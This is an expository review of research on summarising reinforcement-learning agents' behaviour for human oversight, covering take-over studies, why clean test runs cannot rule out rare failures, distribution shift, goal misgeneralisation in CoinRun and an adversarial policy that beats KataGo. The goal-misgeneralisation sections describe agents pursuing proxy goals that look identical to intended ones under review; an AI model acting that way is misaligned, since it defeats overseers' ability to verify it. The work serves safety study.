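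In one session with ASQ-IT, for example, a student had to choose among four possible triggers for a fault. The student watched eight clips for the first option, saw nothing odd and moved on. In all 12 clips for the third option, the car moved to the top lane, and the student was confident enough to skip testing the fourth. This search was efficient because the students knew that there was a fault and that one of the four options triggered it. In a deployment review, nobody can tell the reviewer that a fault exists or provide a short list of possible triggers.

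### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take control from an agent. In their first study, which used the game Pong, each of 72 participants saw either one of five small sets of critical states or only the statement that the policy won 95% of its games. The researchers had put the sets together by hand so that each contained at most one error. Participants then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control in each.

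People who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help than people who saw an error-free set (p < 0.0001 for each). They were also more likely to take control in two of the six situations. People tended to intervene more when the set left out a critical state or included a state that wasn't really critical, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

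Readers responded only weakly to a gap in the summary, even though the game was simple and had only a few states to check. This counts against the argument that readers can notice what a summary leaves out.

The second study used two trained driving policies and 60 people. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once per 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed once per 640 steps, and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw ten critical states from each policy, ten random states from each, or a one-minute recording of each.

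People who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. In the questionnaire, the critical-states group also tended to rate the better policy higher, but the difference in trust wasn't significant. They only differed significantly in agreeing more with the better policy's choice of critical states (p = 0.01).

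Ten pictures per policy therefore helped people tell apart two policies with very similar crash rates. Separating those rates by counting crashes would take about 1.3 million time steps of each policy, assuming independent crashes and the usual 5% significance and 80% power. But the study shows only that people could tell which policy was worse. They could not have learned from the pictures that either policy crashed about 15 times in 10,000 steps.

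### A summary designed for take-overs

*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) designs summaries for this decision. In its model, a person watching the agent can take control at any moment for a fixed number of steps, but incurs a fixed penalty. Taking over is worthwhile if it improves the expected return by more than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the highway driver is about to hold its speed behind a braking vehicle, which is worth −0.5. If the person would slow down instead, which is worth 4.6, taking over gains 4.1 after the penalty. On an empty road, where the agent drives well, taking over loses 1.

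The person has to decide before the agent makes its mistake, and so needs to know in advance where it acts badly. Menkes and colleagues proposed three ways of scoring a summary and tested one of them, Score 3, on people. To calculate it, a program trains a simple classifier on the states and actions in the summary, then checks how well the classifier predicts the agent's actions in other recordings:

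score = average of log P(*a*|*s*)

Here P(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the action *a* that the agent took in state *s*. There are too many possible summaries to check them all, so a genetic algorithm starts with random ones and repeatedly combines those with good scores.

The researchers planted a fault in a driving agent. A well-trained policy controlled the car in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane a crude policy took over that could only speed up or only slow down. The 160 participants watched a summary of five episodes with either a high or a low score. Then, in each of ten questions, they saw two paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. In five of the questions, the agent was about to act badly in one of the scenes. The other five had no clear right answer and didn't count.

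People who saw the high-scoring summary did better (p = 0.02) and were more likely to pick the left lane as the place to intervene. This is direct evidence that the choice of clips can improve take-over decisions. However, every participant saw a summary, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better people do with a summary than without one. Participants also had to choose one scene in each pair, so they never decided whether to intervene at all, and they were not penalised for needless take-overs.

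Score 3 also has a weakness that this fault didn't expose. Menkes and colleagues point out that a take-over summary shouldn't waste space on common situations where the agent's action has little effect, such as changing lanes on an open road. Yet Score 3 is an average over recorded states, so common situations dominate it. Suppose the classifier gives the agent's true action a probability of 0.9 in situations the summary covers and 0.01 in those it doesn't. If the car spends a quarter of its time in the left lane, leaving that lane out lowers the score by about 1.1. Leaving out a situation that makes up one state in 10,000 lowers it by only 0.00045, so the algorithm would probably leave it out.

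Before the main study, Menkes and colleagues ran a pilot in which people watched a summary and then tried to pick out the same agent from several with clearly different policies. If the summary contained a collision, people tended to match it with other scenes containing collisions, regardless of how the agents drove or changed lanes. A reviewer might therefore reject a good agent because its summary included a rare crash, or prefer a worse one whose crashes weren't shown. Amir and Amir had already recommended in 2018 that summaries include how likely each situation is, so that viewers don't give single events too much or too little weight.

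### When a summary makes people trust too much

Huang and colleagues' driving study also had a less reassuring result. Across the seven situations that required a particular action, people who had seen critical states took control from both policies less often than the other groups did. The researchers regard this extra trust as a benefit because the same people still distinguished the better policy from the worse one.

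Whether less intervention is an improvement depends on where people stop intervening. Suppose an agent fails in two of ten dangerous situations. Someone who takes over in 60% of them at random will, on average, miss 0.8 failures and intervene needlessly 4.8 times. If a summary only makes that person more relaxed, so that they take over in 30% at random, needless interventions fall to 2.4 but missed failures rise to 1.4. A summary that helps people tell where the agent will fail should reduce both numbers.

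People intervene too much without good information. In the Pong study, almost half of the people who had seen the policy handle a critical state correctly still took control in a similar one. Fewer such needless interventions probably explain some of the drop in the driving study. But the worse driving policy failed in two of the seven situations, and the significance tests combined all seven, so the overall result doesn't show whether people kept intervening in the two where they needed to.

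Solomon and colleagues found better evidence of well-placed trust. At the end of their experiment, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a final round for a bonus. Among people who had seen the most revealing boards, those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who chose to play. No other group showed this pattern. People in this group also delegated more often than those who had seen random boards (p = 0.02) and more often than the remaining groups, though the latter difference was only marginally significant.

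### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

A reviewer who feels confident after watching a summary may not understand the agent any better. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people chose between the middle and strongest agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but were no more confident. In the second, people comparing the weakest and strongest agents were significantly more confident with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV than with plain HIGHLIGHTS, but not significantly more accurate. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers assume they have seen enough because they don't know what a short summary has omitted.

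In later studies, too, people's confidence did not track their accuracy. Amitai and Amir found large differences in accuracy between their groups but none in confidence or satisfaction. In Septon and colleagues' highway experiment, people who saw the bar charts gave better answers but were no more confident. Readers of SySLLM's written summaries were more confident about one agent but did not identify it more accurately.

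Satisfaction ratings are no more reliable. Solomon and colleagues' participants were about equally satisfied with all the demonstrations. They rated the familiar board highest for helping them see how their corrections had changed the agent, although it was much worse at exposing unhelpful updates. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, team summaries helped people answer more questions correctly, but people showed only a limited preference for them over separate graphs, possibly because the graphs looked like familiar flowcharts.

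An organisation that uses summaries in its reviews therefore can't check them by asking reviewers whether the summaries were clear. It could instead occasionally give reviewers agents with known faults and record how many they catch.

### Who took part, and what they had to find

Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, websites where people do short tasks for pay. Only the ASQ-IT fault-finding study required a technical background, and its students examined an agent they hadn't built. Nineteen of Huber and colleagues' participants had taken an AI course or did AI research. Among them, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three, while those who saw the clips alone averaged 1.6. Experts may be able to use information that confuses other people, but each average comes from only four or five people.

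The engineers who decide whether to deploy an agent would also know the dangers of the task, have more than a few minutes, and be able to run the simulator again when a clip looked strange. None of these experiments measures how much that would help. The evidence also comes largely from one circle of researchers. Ofra Amir, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, is a co-author of all the clip studies described here except Huang and colleagues'.

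The differences people had to find were mostly large or frequent. The strongest Pac-Man agent scored 69% more than the weakest, and the fault in Menkes and colleagues' study affected a whole lane. The trigger in the ASQ-IT study was an ordinary traffic situation, and Solomon and colleagues counted an update as unhelpful only if the average score across 18 boards failed to rise. Differences like these have a good chance of appearing in a handful of clips, and ordinary performance tests would also reveal many of them.

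None of these experiments asked people to estimate how often an agent fails, or rewarded them for recognising that a summary gave too little evidence to judge the agent. A test closer to a deployment review would mix reliable agents with others that fail once in several thousand runs, and let participants approve, reject or ask for more evidence. The clips of most faulty agents would show no failure, so the correct response would be to ask for more evidence.

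## Why can an accurate summary miss a rare failure?

A policy summary can be accurate in every detail and still not reveal a serious fault, because the agent didn't fail in the runs it describes. How likely this is depends on the failure rate and the number of runs.

### What clean runs can rule out

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its episodes, and the result of one episode has no effect on the others. Each episode is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* episodes are all clean is

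(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes on average, there is a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) that 50 recorded episodes will contain no failures. An operator who then runs the agent for 10,000 episodes a day will see about ten failures daily.

A reviewer who has only the clean runs needs to reason in the other direction, from the runs to the rate. The usual method is to find the rate at which *n* clean runs would occur only 5% of the time:

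(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the runs would be more than 95%, so statisticians call it an upper bound with 95% confidence. For 50 runs, the exact bound is 5.8%, and the approximation, 3/50, gives 6%.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in 10,000 episodes | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure |
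|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 | 95% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 60 | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | almost zero |

Fifty runs is a realistic sample size for a summary. Amir and Amir took their HIGHLIGHTS clips from 50 simulations, and the language model in SySLLM read a log of 50 episodes. Even a reviewer who checked every frame of 50 runs and found nothing wrong could not rule out failures in 5% of runs.

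Someone who watches only the summary can't claim the 5.8% bound. If five clips chosen at random from separate runs show no failure, the viewer can conclude only that fewer than 45% of such clips contain one. Claiming the lower bound requires somebody to check the other 45 runs, perhaps with a program that detects crashes.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. The Atari games that Danesh and colleagues studied involve no chance. An agent that always starts from the same position and picks its highest-valued action will therefore play the same game every time, so fifty runs give no more information than one.

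### How much testing would be enough?

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the same formula to calculate how long they would have to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy of a system that just meets this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

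Faster testing can shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli calculate that the average wait would fall to 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day in use and each test took a tenth of a second. Many learned agents run much faster in simulation than in the world, so a developer might record millions of episodes. The bound then applies to the simulator, whose conditions may differ from those in use. Butler and Finelli add that the tester must decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A person can't watch a million episodes, so a program would have to recognise the failures, and its programmer would have to define them in advance.

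The amount of testing also depends on the failure rate the developer has to demonstrate. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock apply the formula to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States leads to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet does have fatal crashes, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

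Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough to support a claim about them. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testing can therefore support claims about moderately rare failures, but a few dozen runs are far too few even for those.

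Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously by September 2026 (Waymo, 2026), almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But they drove those miles after deployment, which exposed passengers and pedestrians to any remaining faults.

Waymo's crash data up to December 2025 also show how much a clean record depends on the distance driven. Its driverless cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death in either Los Angeles or Austin.

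| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 37.9 million | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 10.7 million | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The Los Angeles record is good evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers there. The Austin record isn't enough by itself, because an average human driver would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. Across all its cities, Waymo had 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.22 for human drivers, which is strong evidence of a lower overall rate.

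These totals combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and car safety researchers often pool data this way. But a bound on one policy's failure rate requires runs of that policy. The fault that made the cars pass stopped school buses arrived with a release dated 20 August 2025, so no number of miles driven before then could have revealed it. The crash totals also leave out incidents in which a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit, since no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

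### From the agent's failure to the reviewer's notice

A reviewer will learn of a failure from a summary only if three things happen. The failure has to occur in the recorded runs, the summary has to include it, and the reviewer has to recognise it as a failure. The chance of detection is the product

P(recorded) × P(selected, if recorded) × P(noticed, if selected)

Suppose again that the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes. The selection rule has a 50% chance of including a recorded failure, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing a failure that is in the summary.

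| Review | Recorded | Selected | Noticed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs | 4.9% | 50% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 50 runs, perfect selection | 4.9% | 100% | 80% | 3.9% |
| 50 runs, perfect selection and perfect reader | 4.9% | 100% | 100% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 runs | 95% | 50% | 80% | 38% |

With 50 runs, no improvement in selection or presentation can raise detection above 4.9%. Most research on summaries tries to improve the choice of clips or make them easier to understand, which helps only if the recordings contain a failure. Recording more runs makes that more likely, but the 50% selection rate in the last row is optimistic, because five clips leave out far more of 3,000 runs than of 50.

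A summary can leave out a failure entirely, and a reviewer can completely miss one that it includes. HIGHLIGHTS would almost never select the collision with the pedestrian, because that moment looks unimportant by the agent's own estimates. A reviewer who doesn't know the law on stop arms might watch a car slow for a school bus and then drive on, and see nothing wrong.

A robust agent may fail so rarely that the recorded runs are very unlikely to include a failure for the summary to show. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Fifty rollouts would have a one-in-2,200 chance of including a fall. A tester who picked starting positions at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one, more than the agent needed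 for training. Uesato and colleagues warn that such testing can create a false sense of safety. Their method searches for failures more efficiently by choosing where to test, so it changes which runs the tester records.

### Two agents with the same summary

The limit also applies to summaries that nobody has invented yet. For example, two driving agents, A and B, might act identically except when a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing, which happens in one episode in 1,000. In those episodes, A brakes and B doesn't.

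Suppose a developer runs each agent for 50 episodes with the same starting positions and random events. There is a 95% chance that no pedestrian steps out in any of those episodes, in which case the two sets of recordings will be identical. If the agents also have the same Q-values in the states they visit, any program that builds a summary from the recordings and Q-values will produce the same clips, decision tree or page of text for both.

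B's summary is accurate. Each clip is genuine, and a sentence such as "the agent brakes for pedestrians at crossings" is true of both agents. The recordings don't contain the information that distinguishes the two agents, so the summary can't contain it either.

This puts a limit on the reviewer's judgement. Whatever rule she uses, her chances of approving A and approving B can differ by at most

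1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of episodes in which the agents act differently. Here the limit is 4.9 percentage points. If she would approve the sound agent 90% of the time, she would approve the faulty one at least 85% of the time. She could protect herself by rejecting almost every agent, but then she would reject the good ones as well.

The argument applies to a reviewer who sees only material from the recordings. It may not hold if she can test the agents in situations she chooses, examine the networks themselves, or give a reason to believe that an agent's behaviour in the recorded states reveals its behaviour in unrecorded ones.

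### What would justify looking beyond the recordings?

An accurate summary can miss a rare failure because an agent may handle most cases well and still fail in a similar one. Behaviour is usually smooth, so an agent that brakes for a pedestrian 30 metres away will presumably brake for one at 29 metres. Engineers use the same reasoning when they test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and conclude that it will hold lighter loads. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this reasoning doesn't work for software, because programs fail on particular combinations of events and testers often have no equivalent of weight to increase.

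Neural networks are smoother than most programs, since a small change in the input usually changes the outputs only slightly. But the agent picks the action with the highest value, so a slight change in the values can change its choice. In the pedestrian example, the agent gave keeping its speed a value of 9.9 and braking a value of 9.6, so a difference of 0.3 separated a collision from a safe stop. A verification tool can sometimes prove that an agent's action stays the same within a small region around a recorded state, but a rare and unfamiliar situation will probably lie outside that region.

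Knowing the policy's structure is a better reason. If the developer deploys a small decision tree, the reviewer can read what it does in states that nobody has recorded, and agents A and B would have different trees. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Bastani and colleagues' proof for simplified Pong suggests that some now exist, at least among toy tasks. As Littlewood and Strigini also warned, a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

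Developers sometimes combine several systems in the hope that they will rarely fail together. If two separately trained agents each failed independently once in 1,000 episodes, and an accident required both to fail, the accident rate would be one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments with separately written programs in which the gain was much smaller. Inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. Two driving agents trained in the same simulator, which had no pedestrians, might well both fail every time a pedestrian appeared. Butler and Finelli note that experiments can't confirm independence at very low failure rates, because that would take as much testing as the developer was trying to avoid.

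The reviewer might instead look inside the network. The weights of agents A and B must differ somewhere, but to use that information she would need a way to predict from the weights what an agent does in unrecorded states. She could enter an imagined pedestrian into the network and read the Q-values, but this would reveal B's error only if she had thought of that pedestrian. Partial views of a network can also mislead people, as the saliency maps did in Huber and colleagues' pilot studies.

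That leaves the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini treat each earlier product as a trial that either met its safety target or didn't. If all *n* earlier products succeeded and the reviewer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If all eight earlier products met their targets, there is still an estimated 10% chance that the new agent will miss its own. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new agent resembles the earlier products, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

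Littlewood and Strigini consider a single system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no other information, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Applied to episodes, 50 clean runs give a 50% chance that the next 50 will be clean, and about a 0.5% chance that a day of 10,000 will be. A reviewer with good prior grounds for trusting the agent can be more optimistic, but the optimism then comes from those grounds rather than from the clean runs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

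### Why finding a flaw is easier than excluding one

A single genuine clip of the agent hitting a pedestrian proves that it can do so. But no number of clips without a collision can prove that the agent has no serious flaws, because that claim covers every situation, including those that never came up.

Global explanations are therefore much better suited to rejecting agents than to approving them. In the example with 50 runs, a reviewer who sees the failure can stop the deployment. If she sees nothing wrong, she has learned very little, because a faulty agent would also produce a clean summary 98% of the time. How much a clean summary should affect the deployment decision depends on what else she knows.

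Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers find and fix them early and leave the rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An agent has usually been tested a lot by its final review, so any remaining faults are likely to be ones that a short recording misses.

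A repair also needs checking. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a system, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the system for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure. For example, Waymo had installed its school-bus fix on every affected vehicle by mid-November 2025, but its cars still passed some stopped school buses afterwards.

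### Can understanding reveal failures that nobody has seen?

Statistical arguments like these concern only whether the agent fails, not how it makes decisions. Defenders of global explanations can reply that understanding an agent helps people with cases they have not observed. Amir and Amir hoped for this in 2018, when they wrote that a user who could anticipate a self-driving car's behaviour would be more ready to take control where it might perform badly.

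The highway driver is the strongest example for the reply. It observes only its own car and the four nearest vehicles ahead. Anyone who knows this can predict, without seeing a recorded failure, that it might pull out in front of a faster car coming from behind. The recordings may never show such a crash, because the other vehicles in the simulator all start ahead of the agent. Similarly, a reader who learns that the Freeway agent presses "up" at every step, whatever is on the screen, needs no recorded failure to predict that it will walk into traffic if the cars arrive at different times.

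In both cases the reader knows what information the agent receives or what rule it follows. Clips rarely show either. A reader who watches an agent brake for other cars, red lights and people on crossings will probably conclude that it tries to avoid collisions. This conclusion fits both agent A and agent B. B fails when it departs from its usual strategy, so a reader who understands that strategy well will wrongly predict what B does in those cases.

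Experiments give little reason to expect readers to do better in rare situations than in ordinary ones. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study mostly failed to predict an agent's actions even in small tasks. Those who worked out the agent's goal in the coloured grid task did much better, but that agent did not misjudge the results of its actions.

Understanding an agent is most useful when it helps the reviewer decide what to test. Suppose a faster car approaches from behind in one of every 1,000 episodes. Fifty ordinary runs would probably include no such car, but the reviewer can stage the situation 50 times if the simulator allows it. If the agent always pulls out, the first test will reveal the fault. If all 50 tests are clean and cover the ways such cars really approach, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 5.8% of these encounters. At 10,000 episodes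 a day, that is at most about one such failure every two days, whereas 50 clean ordinary runs would leave room for 580 failures a day from all causes. The tighter bound covers only the danger the reviewer thought of, and it depends on an estimate of how often faster cars appear, which can't be obtained from the summary.

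## Does a summary still hold when conditions change?

A failure rate estimated from recorded runs applies only to the conditions of those runs. An agent with a perfect record in the simulator may fail every time if it meets different situations in use. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use.

Recording more runs will eventually capture a failure that is merely rare, but the runs may never include the situations that a shift in conditions brings. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a small grid world during training. Once trained, it may take almost the same route to its goal every time. If it starts in the top-right room after deployment, no clip from training will show what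 it does there.

### Which changes can training runs prepare a reader for?

Frost and colleagues distinguish five kinds of change and consider whether runs in the training environment could show how the agent would respond. The table applies their categories to driving.

| Change | Driving example | Could training runs show the response? |
|---|---|---|
| New starting point that the agent could have reached in training | The car starts on a slip road | Yes, if something takes the agent there |
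| New state that it could not have reached | A roundabout, when the simulator has none | Unlikely |
| New layout that the network represents much as before | A missing section of crash barrier | Yes |
| Altered dynamics in a few places | Ice on one bridge | Partly |
| Altered dynamics everywhere | Snow on every road | Unlikely |

In the ice example, training runs can't show the skid, but they can show what the agent does once it is facing the wrong way. Frost and colleagues tested only the first kind of change.

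In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) sort changes by whether they affect the starting state, how states become observations, how the policy's choices become actions, the dynamics or the reward. A dirty camera, for example, changes the observations but not the road. In their experiments and the published results they examined, no training method did best under every kind of change. None of the studies they mapped tested a change in observations or in how the policy's choices become actions. They conclude that anyone who calls an agent robust should name the changes it has faced, because coping with one doesn't show that it can cope with another.

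### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

A developer could start the agent in random states of the simulator, but many of these might be impossible to reach in practice. Frost and colleagues instead use a second policy to carry the agent to unfamiliar states:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let an *exploring policy* take over for a fixed number of steps and move to a state that the agent rarely visits.
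3. Return control to the agent and record what it does from there.
4. Show people a random selection of these recordings.

Every state reached in this way is possible, at least in the training environment. Frost and colleagues don't know which states the agent will meet in use, so they aim to cover all reachable states evenly. A developer with better information could steer the exploring policy towards the likely states.

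They tested the method on a grid of four connected rooms, with participants from Mechanical Turk. Each person watched ten clips of an agent and then answered ten questions. The clips were random runs, runs containing the agent's most critical states (those with the lowest entropy), or runs that began after exploration. The first two kinds never showed the room where the agent started in the test.

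In the first task, the agent had learned to reach its goal from the top-left room but usually failed from the room used in the test. People saw the start of a test run and three possible continuations, and had to pick the one that came from the agent they had watched. One wrong answer came from a policy that always succeeded, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way. In the second task, people predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given state.

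| Clips shown | Recognised the agent's behaviour | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| After exploration | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |
| Guessing | 33% | 50% |

The new method did significantly better than the others in the first task. But its participants scored 36%, which is hardly better than guessing, so they still hadn't learned to recognise the agent. The method did better because it no longer misled them. Participants who saw random clips would have done about eight times as well by choosing blindly. They had watched the agent succeed again and again, and probably picked the continuation in which it succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

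The differences in the second task were not significant. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

The samples are small, and the grid was simple enough for the researchers to program a perfect exploring policy by hand. In a larger environment, even perfect exploration would leave gaps. If the four rooms are the same size, ten starting points chosen uniformly at random have a 94% chance of including any given room. If a fault affects only one reachable state in 1,000, they have a 1% chance of including that state.

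Vamshi and Yang (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They gave 25 people a set of *prototypes* for a racing car, which are real moments from its runs that each represent one action, such as braking. Another 25 people were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in ten familiar scenes, where it drove safely, and ten scenes with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed. The groups gave similar ratings to the familiar scenes. In the new scenes, the group with prototypes rated safety more accurately than the group without them, which tended to overestimate it.

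Vamshi and Yang report no significance tests for this difference. Their results also can't show whether people understood the car or just noticed that a scene looked strange, because every strange scene ended in failure. The prototypes may have helped only by showing people which scenes were normal for the car. That would still be useful to a passenger, but a reviewer also needs to know which unfamiliar scenes the car can handle.

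### Two goals that produce the same clips

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

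Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. A less skilled agent might get stuck or die, and that failure would be easy to recognise.

In every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions. An agent with either goal would therefore produce the same clips, like the two driving agents that differed only in front of a pedestrian. A written summary might describe the agent as "reliably reaching the coin". This would be true of the training runs, but most readers would take it as a description of the agent's goal.

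Moving the coin makes the difference visible, but a summary could still leave it out. Langosco and colleagues compared the agent's value estimates across 950 images, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. An importance score based on such estimates would therefore probably be low at the moment when the agent runs past the coin.

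A few clips with a moved coin might even wrongly suggest that the agent seeks the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with standard training still collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, so a random clip from these tests would more likely than not show the agent taking it. But a baseline agent collected the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the first agent's small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

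### What a summary would have to show

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the situations that can separate two goals. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a *proxy goal*, such as going right. A level θ is *non-distinguishing* if

best policies for R̃ in θ ⊆ best policies for R in θ

In such a level, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the intended goal. A summary must include distinguishing levels to separate the two goals. In CoinRun, these levels should place the coin well away from the route to the end, so that the agent can't collect it by accident. The summary should also say how many such levels the agent attempted and how often it took the coin.

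A reviewer can't assume that an agent has the right goal just because its training included some levels that distinguish that goal from a proxy. If those levels make up 1% of training and scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 from its average score, so training puts little pressure on it to change. In two of the three maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, agents with standard training kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, they stopped at about 1%.

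The threshold also varied in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level. Nobody could have predicted these thresholds from clips of the agents.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training with a second program that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This program tends to find distinguishing levels and use them more often. In one game, this corrected the agent's goal when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The method fails if the program has no way to find or create such levels. In another game, one version did worse than standard training because its estimates of the best possible score were wrong.

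Ruling out one proxy may leave others. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, not simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept going. Its value estimates were highest just before the wall, so a reader who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

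### Carrying a readable description to a new place

A readable surrogate also predicts what an agent will do in new surroundings, though not always correctly. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could explain an agent's recorded actions. The method, ROTE, weights each program by how well it fits the recording, then uses the weighted programs to predict what the agent will do next.

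In one test, ROTE observed an agent for 20 steps in a grid world and predicted its next ten actions in a different grid, without revising the programs. It did significantly better than three other methods (p < 0.001), though it was less accurate than in the original grid. The agents followed scripts that the researchers had written, such as patrolling anticlockwise, so a short program could describe each one correctly, which may not be true of a neural policy.

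The weights also can't distinguish between programs that fit the recording equally well. If one program goes right and another seeks the coin, both fit the training levels equally well, so their relative weights stay at their starting values. But a reviewer could run both programs on new levels until they act differently, and then test the real agent on one of those levels.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

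An opponent can cause a distribution shift deliberately, by steering an agent into situations that its training never covered. The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

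The adversary used at most 14% as much computing power in training as KataGo, and it plays so badly in general that amateurs beat it. Against KataGo, it lures its opponent into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Its success depends on how many positions KataGo examines before each move:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 (already superhuman) | 97.3% |
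| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Searching ten million positions for a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a program.

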